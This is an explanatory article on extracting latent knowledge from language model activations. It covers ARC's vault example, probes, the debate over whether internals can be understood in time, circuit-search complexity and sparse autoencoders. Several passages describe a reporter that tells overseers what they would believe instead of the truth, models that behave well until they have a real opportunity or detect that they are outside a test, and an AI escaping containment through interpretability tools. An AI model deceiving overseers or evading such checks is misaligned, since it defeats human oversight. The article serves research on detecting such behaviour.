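# Extracting what an AI model knows from its internals when research time is short

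## What it means to extract a model's knowledge from its internals

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. To make each prediction, it calculates many intermediate numbers, which can contain information that never appears in the output. Researchers call this information latent knowledge. To extract it, they build a reader, which is any method that turns the intermediate numbers into an answer, a score or a description that a person can use.

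Asking a model directly takes less work than examining its internals, and it often works. But EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that basic training rewards a model for likely text, and because people often write false things, the most likely continuation is not always true. Developers also can't find out what a model has learned by looking at its design. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how these systems learn but have no such control over what they learn.

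### From a sentence to activations

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The unfinished sentence "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a starting list of numbers in a table. In Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, each with two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list at "is" can pick up information from "capital" and "France". A feed-forward step then works on each token's list separately and can turn that combination into something that points towards Paris.

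Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there. If h(t, l) is the list for token t as it enters layer l, then

h(t, l+1) = h(t, l) + attention(t, l) + feed-forward(t, l),

where the feed-forward step takes the sum of the first two terms as its input. This running total is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. After the last layer the model converts the list at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should come out on top.

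Processing five tokens through 32 layers, with 4,096 entries per token at each layer, produces about 655,000 numbers for one word of output. A transcript of 10,000 tokens produces 1.3 billion, and none of them is labelled. Much of the information in them has little to do with the next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that used the residual stream to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, the truth of statements and even the right answers to questions the model had got wrong. Researchers usually did this with a probe, a small and typically linear classifier trained on labelled activations.

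### The guarded vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, gave the problem its name. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for a person to operate. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record next. The system searches through many action sequences, scores the predicted footage for each by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

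Some plans end with a thief taking the diamond while a faked image plays in front of the camera. The predicted footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, so the person approves. But the predictor almost certainly represents the fake somewhere, because the fake is the reason the camera still shows a diamond. If the person could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer that drew on this representation, a single "no" would let them reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked or anything else about the predictor. Getting that answer is a far smaller task than explaining the whole network, which is much of why people hope extraction can be quick.

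The obvious way to get such a reader (ARC's word is "reporter") is to attach it to the predictor, collect simple situations in which a person can tell what happened, and train it until its answers match the person's. Two very different readers would pass this training:

- The direct translator reports what the model itself takes to be true. The predictor might store what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond among the points and returns the matching phrase.
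- The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. It takes the actions and the predicted footage, and ignores whatever else the predictor has worked out.

The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal. The two situations with identical footage come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can a person label it correctly? | Human simulator | Direct translator |
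|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the image | Diamond on pedestal | No | "Yes" | "No" |

When a person can label a case correctly, the direct translator, which reports the truth, and the human simulator, which reports what the person would conclude, give the same answer. They therefore receive the same loss, the error score that training drives down, and adding more questions of this kind does not help distinguish them. Faulty labels do harm, because if a fake fools a labeller, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

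Because the two readers score equally, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn, and the wrong one may be simpler. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A reader that translates must store the full cell pattern behind every object that people recognise, which takes storage proportional to the pattern's size. A description of how people expect those objects to behave grows more slowly, so when the objects are large enough, a reader that simulates the person is the simpler program.

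In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. One family of proposals started from the last two rows of the table. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so these proposals rewarded readers whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. ARC responded with a counterexample, a reader that uses the activations as random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find compatible with the footage. Its answers vary, but they still don't report what happened. Worst-case arguments like this one show that a method can fail, but not how often ordinary training on a real model would go wrong.

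The same limit applies to the formal version that Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved. They separate truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer matches the world. An honest answer y to a question about some variable Y is the value that the system's own model of the world, A, makes most probable given its inputs:

Pr_A(Y = y | inputs) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | inputs) for every alternative ŷ.

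In their example, a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. "Predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would mark" fit the labels equally well, and give different results only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem applies to any evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. So feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, even with perfect labels. The proof doesn't establish how likely a simulator is, and it doesn't cover methods that inspect a system's internals and select for honesty. Access to the internals is not sufficient either. ARC's reader has all the predictor's activations from the start, but the ambiguity remains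 because only the reader's answers affect the training.

### Three senses of "know"

We naturally say that the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define the word, and rely on informal signs, such as a feature of the computation that tracks the fact and thereby helps explain why the model predicts well. Much of the disagreement about extraction comes from confusing three claims of different strengths. Information is decodable if a reader can recover it from the activations. The model uses the information if changing it inside the network changes what the network does. The model asserts the information if its output states it when somebody asks.

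To separate what a model knows from what it outputs, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Asked to judge "24 + 35 = 69", the model should output "True" for Bob and "False" for Alice. The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. Averaged over their tasks and models, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The figure was 75% when they trained the probes only on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions.

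In the Bob prompts, then, a probe can decode the correct verdict while the model outputs the opposite. The probe scores don't show whether the model uses the correct verdict. A probe would succeed whether the network draws on that verdict to arrive at Bob's answer or computes it as a by-product and reaches Bob's answer by a separate route. We can test this by shifting the activation along the direction the probe reads and checking whether the output changes.

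Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran interventions of this kind on Pythia, an open family of models with public checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. Probes read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage tested, at all six model sizes. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push of equal strength. Xun pushed at only one layer, and along the direction best suited to reading, so the models may still have used the variable by some other path. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that reading and steering both worked fairly well in two small Llama models, whereas in Qwen3 14B the information was often readable but gave only weak control over the output. Researchers seem to have to check model by model how far decodable information is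 also used.

A model can assert something different from what can be decoded from its internals without any deceit, because models also make simple mistakes. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had just output a wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate.

Decodability is the easiest of the three to demonstrate and to overrate. When a model runs deterministically, the input fixes every activation, so, as *Before the Choice* (2026) stresses, the activations contain no information in the strict sense that was not already in the input. The layers make some of that information easy to extract. A powerful enough decoder could work out the answer itself from traces of the prompt and appear to have found it in the model. Some philosophers would require much more than decodability before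 calling something a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose conditions *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

In the vault example, decoding a "no" from the predictor would be enough if the overseer could trust it. The overseer has more reason to trust information that the predictor uses. If the predictor relies on a piece of information to make accurate forecasts, training pushes it to keep that information accurate too. Training doesn't put the same pressure on information that is only a by-product of the predictor's computation.

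### Three limits on time

The longest of the relevant periods is the one before AI systems become too capable for people to oversee. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, gives a personal estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In that event, Christiano expects efforts to buy time to yield "months or years rather than decades", and thinks even a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve. The 2021 report had already raised the related worry that there might be little time between when experiments on the problem become easy and when people urgently need the solution. Research programmes have to fit within this limit, so a method that would take thirty years to develop is too slow, however well it might eventually work.

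In an audit before release, the auditor has days or weeks to judge whether a finished model hides something, using existing tools. How long this takes depends largely on how much those tools need rebuilding, since a probe fitted to one model's activations does not normally work on another. It also depends on whether the auditor knows what to ask. The question about the diamond in the vault is obvious in advance, but finding the right question in an audit may take up most of the time.

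Once a model is in use, the limit is computation per transcript. ARC's problem statement requires that the model with the reader attached run in about the same time as before and take about as much computation to train. A linear probe on one activation of Llama-2 7B needs 4,096 multiplications, while a second language model of that size, reading the activations and replying in words, needs roughly seven billion for each token it processes.

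A method can meet one of these limits and miss another. An explanation of a whole network might take years to find but then need little compute to consult. A language model that answers questions about activations could be available today but need too much compute to run on every conversation.

Researchers disagree widely about what is feasible. The most pessimistic think nobody can understand detailed internal data in time. Advocates of probes think this is unnecessary, because simple classifiers can extract the few answers that matter. Others train language models to describe activations in words. ARC is now pursuing explanations of whole networks, which it hopes a search procedure can find automatically.

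## The argument that detailed internals cannot be understood in time

Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, makes the pessimistic case. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its output. Park's target is the fine-grained kind, which tries to identify the circuits responsible, meaning groups of connected components that together carry out one task. The argument concerns future systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work about as well as people, and it runs roughly as follows:

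1. Large trained networks resemble biological systems more than they resemble software that an engineer designs part by part. Training, like evolution, builds intricate structure that nobody planned.
2. Biological systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find their future state is to run them step by step.
3. Networks on the scale of AGI, interacting with their surroundings, are therefore plausibly irreducible too.
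4. Nothing predicts an irreducible system more efficiently than running it in its exact environment, and detailed internal data offers no shortcut.
5. Researchers with only a short time may therefore be unable to interpret such a network in detail, or to elicit its latent knowledge from detailed data.

Park allows that a detailed causal understanding may be possible with enough time and computing power, so the argument is mainly about the years before AI systems become too capable to oversee. Park's section on latent knowledge only refers readers back to the point about circuits. The argument therefore applies to latent knowledge only if extracting an answer from a system is the same kind of task as predicting the system.

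### The evidence from biology

For the first premise, Park relies on Chris Olah, a leading researcher on network internals, who has compared the elegance of machine learning to that of biology rather than physics. Stephen Wolfram, who developed the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s, makes a similar comparison in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, where he connects both machine learning and biological evolution to irreducibility. The resemblance seems fair, but we can't infer from it which questions about a network lack a shortcut.

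The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from ecology. Park quotes Beckage and colleagues, who contrast ecosystems with the solar system. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between. Ecologists usually can't do this because they can't list in advance which features of a habitat will matter, many species interact, and organisms create new conditions as they go. For example, Park says ecologists find it very hard to predict the effects of invasive species and how ecosystems will respond to climate change.

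Ecologists can still make some forecasts, such as a forest's approximate mix of species, even when they can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy. Park accepts that coarse-grained models, which leave out most of the detail, can make robust predictions even in new conditions if their first principles are about right. But these predictions are narrow. Fisher's principle, for example, correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring, which is only one of countless traits. Park would therefore rather rely on simple safety measures, such as limiting what an AI system can do, than on any plan that depends on interpreting its internals.

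Beckage and colleagues also remark that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight by tracing the chain of interactions, even when they could not have predicted it. Park quotes this as a warning that explanation may not help with prediction. The remark also weakens the case against extraction, because someone who asks what a model has already worked out is asking in hindsight.

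Park's main warning example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European effort to simulate the brain from its individual neurons up. About a year after it began, nearly a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it. Peter Dayan of University College London called its apparent goal of a larger simulation "radically premature". Park attributes the project's failure to computational irreducibility, and expects detailed interpretation of large networks to fail too.

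Irreducibility alone can't explain that failure, because it rules out only shortcuts, and a simulation works through the steps. The more obvious obstacle was that nobody could measure all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Researchers who study an artificial neural network, by contrast, have a record of every connection and can run the network whenever they like.

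Beren, a commenter on Park's essay who had worked in neuroscience, thought the project might equally have been a case of ordinary mismanagement and hype. Beren also contrasted neuroscience with interpretability research. A neuroscientist may train mice for months, insert probes and get noisy readings from a tiny fraction of the cells. An interpretability researcher loads a model, changes one internal value exactly, observes all the effects, and tries again on an identical copy.

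Park had already considered the advantage of easy access in the essay and expected it to speed up progress only moderately. In reply to Beren, Park agreed that neuroscience advances at a decent rate for a science, but said that this was probably too slow for a short deadline and that speed had been the main point.

### Forecasting a pattern and reading it

We can see the difference between forecasting a system and reading it in Rule 30, a simple program that Wolfram has studied for about forty years. It is a cellular automaton, which fills a grid one row at a time by applying a fixed rule to the row above. Each cell is black (1) or white (0), and Rule 30 sets a new cell from the three cells above it:

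new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

The new cell is black if either the cell above and to the left is black or at least one of the other two cells above it is, but not both. Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The pattern soon becomes so irregular that the middle column passes standard tests of randomness.

We can find the middle cell of row 1,000 by filling in every row down to it. This takes about a million cell updates, and the work grows with the square of the row number. Some automata allow a much faster method. For Rule 150, which differs from Rule 30 by one term in its formula, the cell beside the centre in row n depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an odd or even number of zeros. A person can work that out for row 1,000 in seconds.

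Nobody has found anything similar for the middle column of Rule 30. In 2019, Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* offered $10,000 for settling whether computing the nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. Wolfram strongly suspects it does, but the web page *Rule 30*, from Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, still listed the question as open in October 2026. If irreducibility remains unproved for a one-line rule, we should treat it as a conjecture for AGI too.

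Other cells in the same pattern are easy to predict. Along the right-hand edge, every diagonal repeats with a period that is a power of two. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) gives the rightmost 121 non-white diagonals up to row 2^40, or about a trillion. Computing every cell to that depth would take roughly 10^24 updates.

Shortcuts can also appear when we ask for less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld built simplified automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of more complicated ones without the small-scale detail. At least one of the more complicated automata was irreducible. So even if a whole system is irreducible, as Park claims in the third premise, answering a particular question about it may not take much computation.

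Once somebody has computed row 1,000, reading its middle cell takes a single lookup. Extracting latent knowledge is mostly similar, because the model has computed all its activations by the end of the run and a reader only has to interpret them. In the vault example, the predictor has already worked out what will happen to the diamond, including the theft. If the theft were too complicated for the predictor to foresee, it would have no latent knowledge of the theft to extract.

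Reading a network is harder than reading Rule 30 in one respect. We know what a black cell is and where to find it, but activations have no labels, and superposition makes many concepts overlap in the same numbers. A network is more like a Rule 30 pattern whose rows someone has scrambled with a fixed secret code. Breaking the code might take years or an afternoon, and we couldn't tell which from the irreducibility of Rule 30. Once we had the code, we could read any row with little computation.

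An overseer who wants to know what a model will do in a new setting still has to forecast. The activations from today's prompt don't contain the model's response to a prompt that nobody has written yet. In the comments, Park cites another automaton, Code 1599, in which changing one starting cell can change the whole pattern. Similarly, researchers might know everything about a model's internals and still fail to predict its behaviour because they don't know what it will encounter.

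An overseer can avoid some of this by keeping the reader running while the system is in use. If the overseer checks each plan for the vault just before the system carries it out, they don't have to predict months in advance which plans it will propose. But the reader still has to work in situations unlike those in which researchers built and tested it.

### The chess program and other replies

Several commenters on Park's essay agreed that nobody could predict an AGI's every action without running it, but denied that this ruled out useful extraction. One of them, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. We can't predict its moves without running it, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. Suppose researchers looked inside a similar program and found that it searched through sequences of moves and gave high scores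 to positions in which it was clearly ahead. They could make an educated guess that it was a good player before it had played a game. They would be using detailed internal data, but only to make a coarse prediction that takes little effort.

Erik also imagined researchers finding a computation that checks whether a model is still in a test environment. If they changed the result of that check and the model started trying to scam people, they would have learned something important without understanding the rest of the network. Erik called this scenario "unrealistically optimistic", but couldn't see how irreducibility ruled it out.

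Park agreed that researchers might extract such facts quickly with extreme luck, but expected useful information to arrive slowly in practice. This prediction about the rate of research doesn't follow from the premises about irreducible systems. Park added that a dangerous AI might exploit interpretability tools to escape its test environment, so slow progress could be worse than none. Park preferred to run the system under strict containment, much as virologists handle dangerous pathogens. Beren replied that these tools would be hard for a model to exploit without information about which ones researchers were using, and that researchers could apply some of them before running the model.

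Running the system is a poor substitute for extracting what the model knows when the worry is deception. As Erik pointed out, a deceptive model may behave well until it has a real opportunity, so testers must either fool it into thinking it has one or actually give it one. In the vault example, carrying out a plan is likewise the surest way to learn whether it loses the diamond, but a bad plan would lose the diamond before anyone could reject it.

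Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument "proves much too much", because people are presumably as irreducible as any AI system, yet we predict each other well enough by thinking about goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed completely, and said the essay's point was that intentions are hard to identify from access to a brain. Beth had already accepted that, but had thought the essay was arguing something else. The difficulty matters because an overseer may want to read a model's intentions, but it is a problem with decoding, while Park's premises are about forecasting.

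Park did offer an argument about decoding, by analogy with genetics. Biologists learned almost entirely by watching behaviour that evolution gave animals a drive to mate rather than a direct drive to maximise their number of descendants. They still have little idea which genes produce the drive to mate. Park thinks deceptive intent may be spread through a network in a similarly complicated way. The comparison is reasonable, but a probe attempts something closer to pausing an animal and reading the current state of its drives, which geneticists can't do.

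A commenter replying to Park's answer to Beth questioned the concept of irreducibility because it treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. The commenter also noticed that Park sometimes asked for predictions "likely to be valid" in new conditions and sometimes for ones "guaranteed to be valid". Hardly any science offers such guarantees. Coarse models extend to new conditions poorly in ecology but rather well in chemistry, and the commenter doubted that anyone could say in advance which field interpretability would resemble.

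The replies leave one objection largely unanswered. A commenter who defended Park argued that finding a few obvious kinds of deception would not show that researchers could find every route by which an AI might cause lethal harm. Some of those routes would depend on interactions with the outside world that the model doesn't represent, so no method of reading its internals could reveal those interactions.

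### The size of the model and the cost of finding circuits

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also start from the idea that AI models are complex systems, and add an argument about size. An advanced model's learned numbers take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

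This is a good argument against summarising a whole network in a paragraph, but a much weaker one against extracting a single yes-or-no answer about the diamond. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a method that reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. They reject the detailed explanation of mechanisms but are optimistic about working with internals at a higher level.

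Their warning about exceptions applies to any simplified account, because it will leave out rare cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. For example, a reader could give the right answer for thousands of ordinary plans and fail on the one that involves a faked image.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers looked for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion learned numbers, that handled one specific task. Finding a relevant group of components took months of intensive effort, which an auditor with only days or weeks couldn't spend. The group also performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task.

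But the Chinchilla study measures how long people took with the tools of 2023, and other AI systems can do some of the work. *The Story So Far* describes how researchers used smaller AIs to map the features of an artificially simple model with 512 neurons. They had some early success, but by 2024–2025 they were confused again. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns of the field as a whole "roughly nonexistent", while Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sees the number of successes rising fast.

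Complexity theory can show how hard it is to find a circuit without relying on researchers' track record. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) defines several versions of the search and proves how hard each one is. In one version, the task is to find a set of at most k neurons that still produces the network's output on a single input after all the other neurons are deleted. We can check a proposed set quickly by running it, but finding one is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no method can do it efficiently for every network. Even a network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 subsets, far too many to try one by one.

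The search becomes harder still if the circuit has to work on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, since it may fail on an input nobody has tried. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several of these problems are also hard to approximate, so accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't always make the search easier.

Less demanding searches can be fast. Adolfi and colleagues show that, for a single input, an efficient method can find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose we delete the network's neurons one by one, in any order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so some deletion must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a deletion in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit left just before that deletion may still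 contain a great many neurons that it doesn't need.

These hardness proofs have a limited scope. They cover multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers like those in a transformer's feed-forward steps, and they treat individual neurons as the parts of a circuit. They also concern the worst case, which might be a network built to encode a difficult logic puzzle. Ordinarily trained networks could be much easier to analyze. The proofs are also about finding circuits, which many methods for extracting a model's knowledge don't require. For example, fitting a linear probe to labelled activations is a routine calculation, even on a large model.

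Experiments on small networks suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived cases. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes perceptrons with only two inputs and two hidden layers, trained to imitate logic gates such as "and" and "or". The researchers wanted to count every circuit that reproduced a gate perfectly, but there were so many candidates that they tested only those that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The number of possible interpretations of a single circuit also grew exponentially with its size. An auditor who completes the search may therefore still have to choose between several explanations.

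Practical methods avoid the worst-case cost by settling for less than the smallest possible circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which infers connections from recorded activations. Its cost grows in proportion to

M × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε),

where M is the number of recorded examples, L the number of places in the network under study, d the number of values at each place, and ε the error that the user tolerates. For a model the size of Llama-2 7B, with two places in each of 32 layers and 4,096 values at each, this comes to roughly 34 billion operations per example before the factor for accuracy. That is about as much as the model itself needs to process five tokens. A computer can therefore produce a candidate circuit quickly, but somebody still has to work out what the circuit means and whether it is the right one.

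### Forecasting and cost as separate problems

Park's argument is strongest as a claim about forecasting. Researchers who have studied a model on the inputs available to them can't, in general, calculate what it will do in very different circumstances, and they can't run it in an environment that doesn't exist yet. They can hope to make coarse predictions, such as that a chess program will win, but these may fail in the unusual conditions where they matter most. Certifying a model's future behaviour from its present activations is therefore a much bolder claim than reporting what the model represents now.

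The claim that decoding takes too long is weaker, because it rests on research so far. The months spent analyzing Chinchilla are evidence that tracing circuits by hand is too slow for an audit, but they show much less about how long it takes to extract a single answer or what automated tools can do. Neither irreducibility nor the hardness proofs show that ARC's automated search for explanations must fail on the networks that training actually produces. Researchers will have to find out by building tools that read internals and measuring how much time and compute they need.

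## Why activations are hard to read, and attempts to split them into parts

Any tool that reads a model's internals must process a lot of data, and larger models produce more. Llama-2 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 entries per token in each, so a 10,000-token transcript produces about 6.5 billion residual-stream numbers, five times as many as in the 7B model described earlier. At two bytes each, they take up 13 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes for the transcript itself.

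Activations are hard to read mainly because a single entry rarely stands for anything by itself, so we can't just label entry 5,017 "diamond" and watch whether its value rises. The number of entries is a smaller obstacle, since a computer can process them quickly.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025). They seem to do this through superposition, in which each concept gets a direction (a pattern across all of the activation's entries) and the directions overlap.

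Suppose a layer has only two entries, and the model needs three concepts. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

diamond = (1, 0)
thief = (−0.5, 0.87)
camera = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only the diamond is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If we treat negative scores as zero, the scores are exactly right. If the diamond and the thief are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each scores only 0.5. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

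The arrangement therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. It also makes single entries ambiguous, since a first entry of −0.5 could mean either the thief or the camera.

Researchers have seen small artificial networks arrange concepts this way, which, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), proves that superposition happens in at least some situations. Large models have much more room for it, because two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the example. *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model can store far more concepts than it has entries, with only small errors.

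Some of the overlap may be useful to the model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models align the directions of related concepts, though the evidence comes from a fairly small set of concepts with human ratings. A method that treats all overlap as interference could throw away information about how concepts are related.

A concept may also appear at only some tokens and some layers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect that when a user makes a harmful request, the Gemma 2 model collects the evidence of harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn. Examining only the activations at the harmful words might miss it. A model can also work out one step of an answer in an early layer and the next step in a later one, so a method that reads only one layer may find only part of the reasoning.

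### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo superposition. They record many activations from one layer and train a small network to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called features. The DeepMind team built dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Gemma 2 9B where each activation has only 3,584 numbers.

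1. The encoder gives every feature a score, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where h is the activation, W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers, and ReLU changes negative scores to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds them up to rebuild the activation: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary.
3. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that pushes most scores to zero, and λ sets its strength.

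Without the penalty, training would not push the SAE toward simple descriptions. In the two-dimensional example, we can rebuild the activation (1, 0) from the diamond alone with a score of 1. We can also rebuild it with scores of 2 for the diamond, 1 for the thief and 1 for the camera, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second.

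This penalty also shrinks the scores of features that are present. Newer designs avoid this problem. A Top-k SAE keeps only the k highest scores, with k usually between 32 and 150, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

After training, the features are numbered directions with no descriptions, so researchers usually use another language model to work out what each one means. They show it passages that activate a feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and ask it to describe the feature. They then ask it to predict from the description how strongly the feature will respond to new passages, and score the description by how well the predictions match the feature's actual activations.

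An average of these scores can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features account for nearly all of the reconstructed activations. The average would look excellent, so they recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) still describes reliable labelling as a challenge. Its method examines both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs the feature promotes, including its effects through later parts of the network.

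### What the dictionary misses

Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may hardly ever activate. Concepts that the auditor cares about may also have no feature. An SAE learns from the activations its builders collect, and DeepMind's first SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary web-style text that included no conversations written by the model.

Other features are at the wrong level of detail. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature may split into several. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into features for investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into features that respond to the word "bank" in any context. In the vault example, an auditor looking for a feature for "the diamond is gone" might find dozens for kinds of tools, disguises and camera faults, but none for the missing diamond.

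A general feature can also have unexpected gaps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. Researchers call this absorption. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would then miss "short", and could not predict this from the feature's label.

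The rebuilt activation also differs from the original, and the difference can contain information the model needs. One way to measure this is to put the rebuilt version back into the network and see whether the network still works. Researchers tested an 18-layer model this way, replacing every feed-forward step with features from a related method that covers all the layers together. Barez and colleagues report that the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts.

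### Google DeepMind's test

Despite these faults, SAEs might still be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful user requests. They expected SAEs to do especially well on unfamiliar kinds of requests, because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The training set had 4,046 examples, and another 3,850 from different datasets were kept for the hardest test. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful-looking text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that hadn't appeared in training.

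An ordinary linear probe on the original activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data properly. Classifiers with about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar test. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

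Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the rebuilt activations to measure how much information the SAE had lost. The AUROC was lower than with a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on the familiar test and 0.048 on the unfamiliar one, so testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the loss.

The reason for the poor results is unclear. The SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts, or it may have learned accidental patterns just as well as real ones. The model might also represent "harmful intent" only as a blend of many concepts, never as a single one. In that case the SAE could be working properly, but an overseer would still want to know whether the user intended harm.

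The SAEs helped the team check the data. One of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before the main comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such patterns with simple methods that didn't use SAEs. They also tested SAE classifiers on many datasets, and these rarely beat standard ones. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a stronger method for comparison.

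The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them for exploration, including in audits. That seems reasonable, because the probe could do better only because the researchers already knew what to look for and had thousands of labelled examples. An SAE needs neither, so it can help researchers find questions nobody had thought of, even if it's a poor way to answer them.

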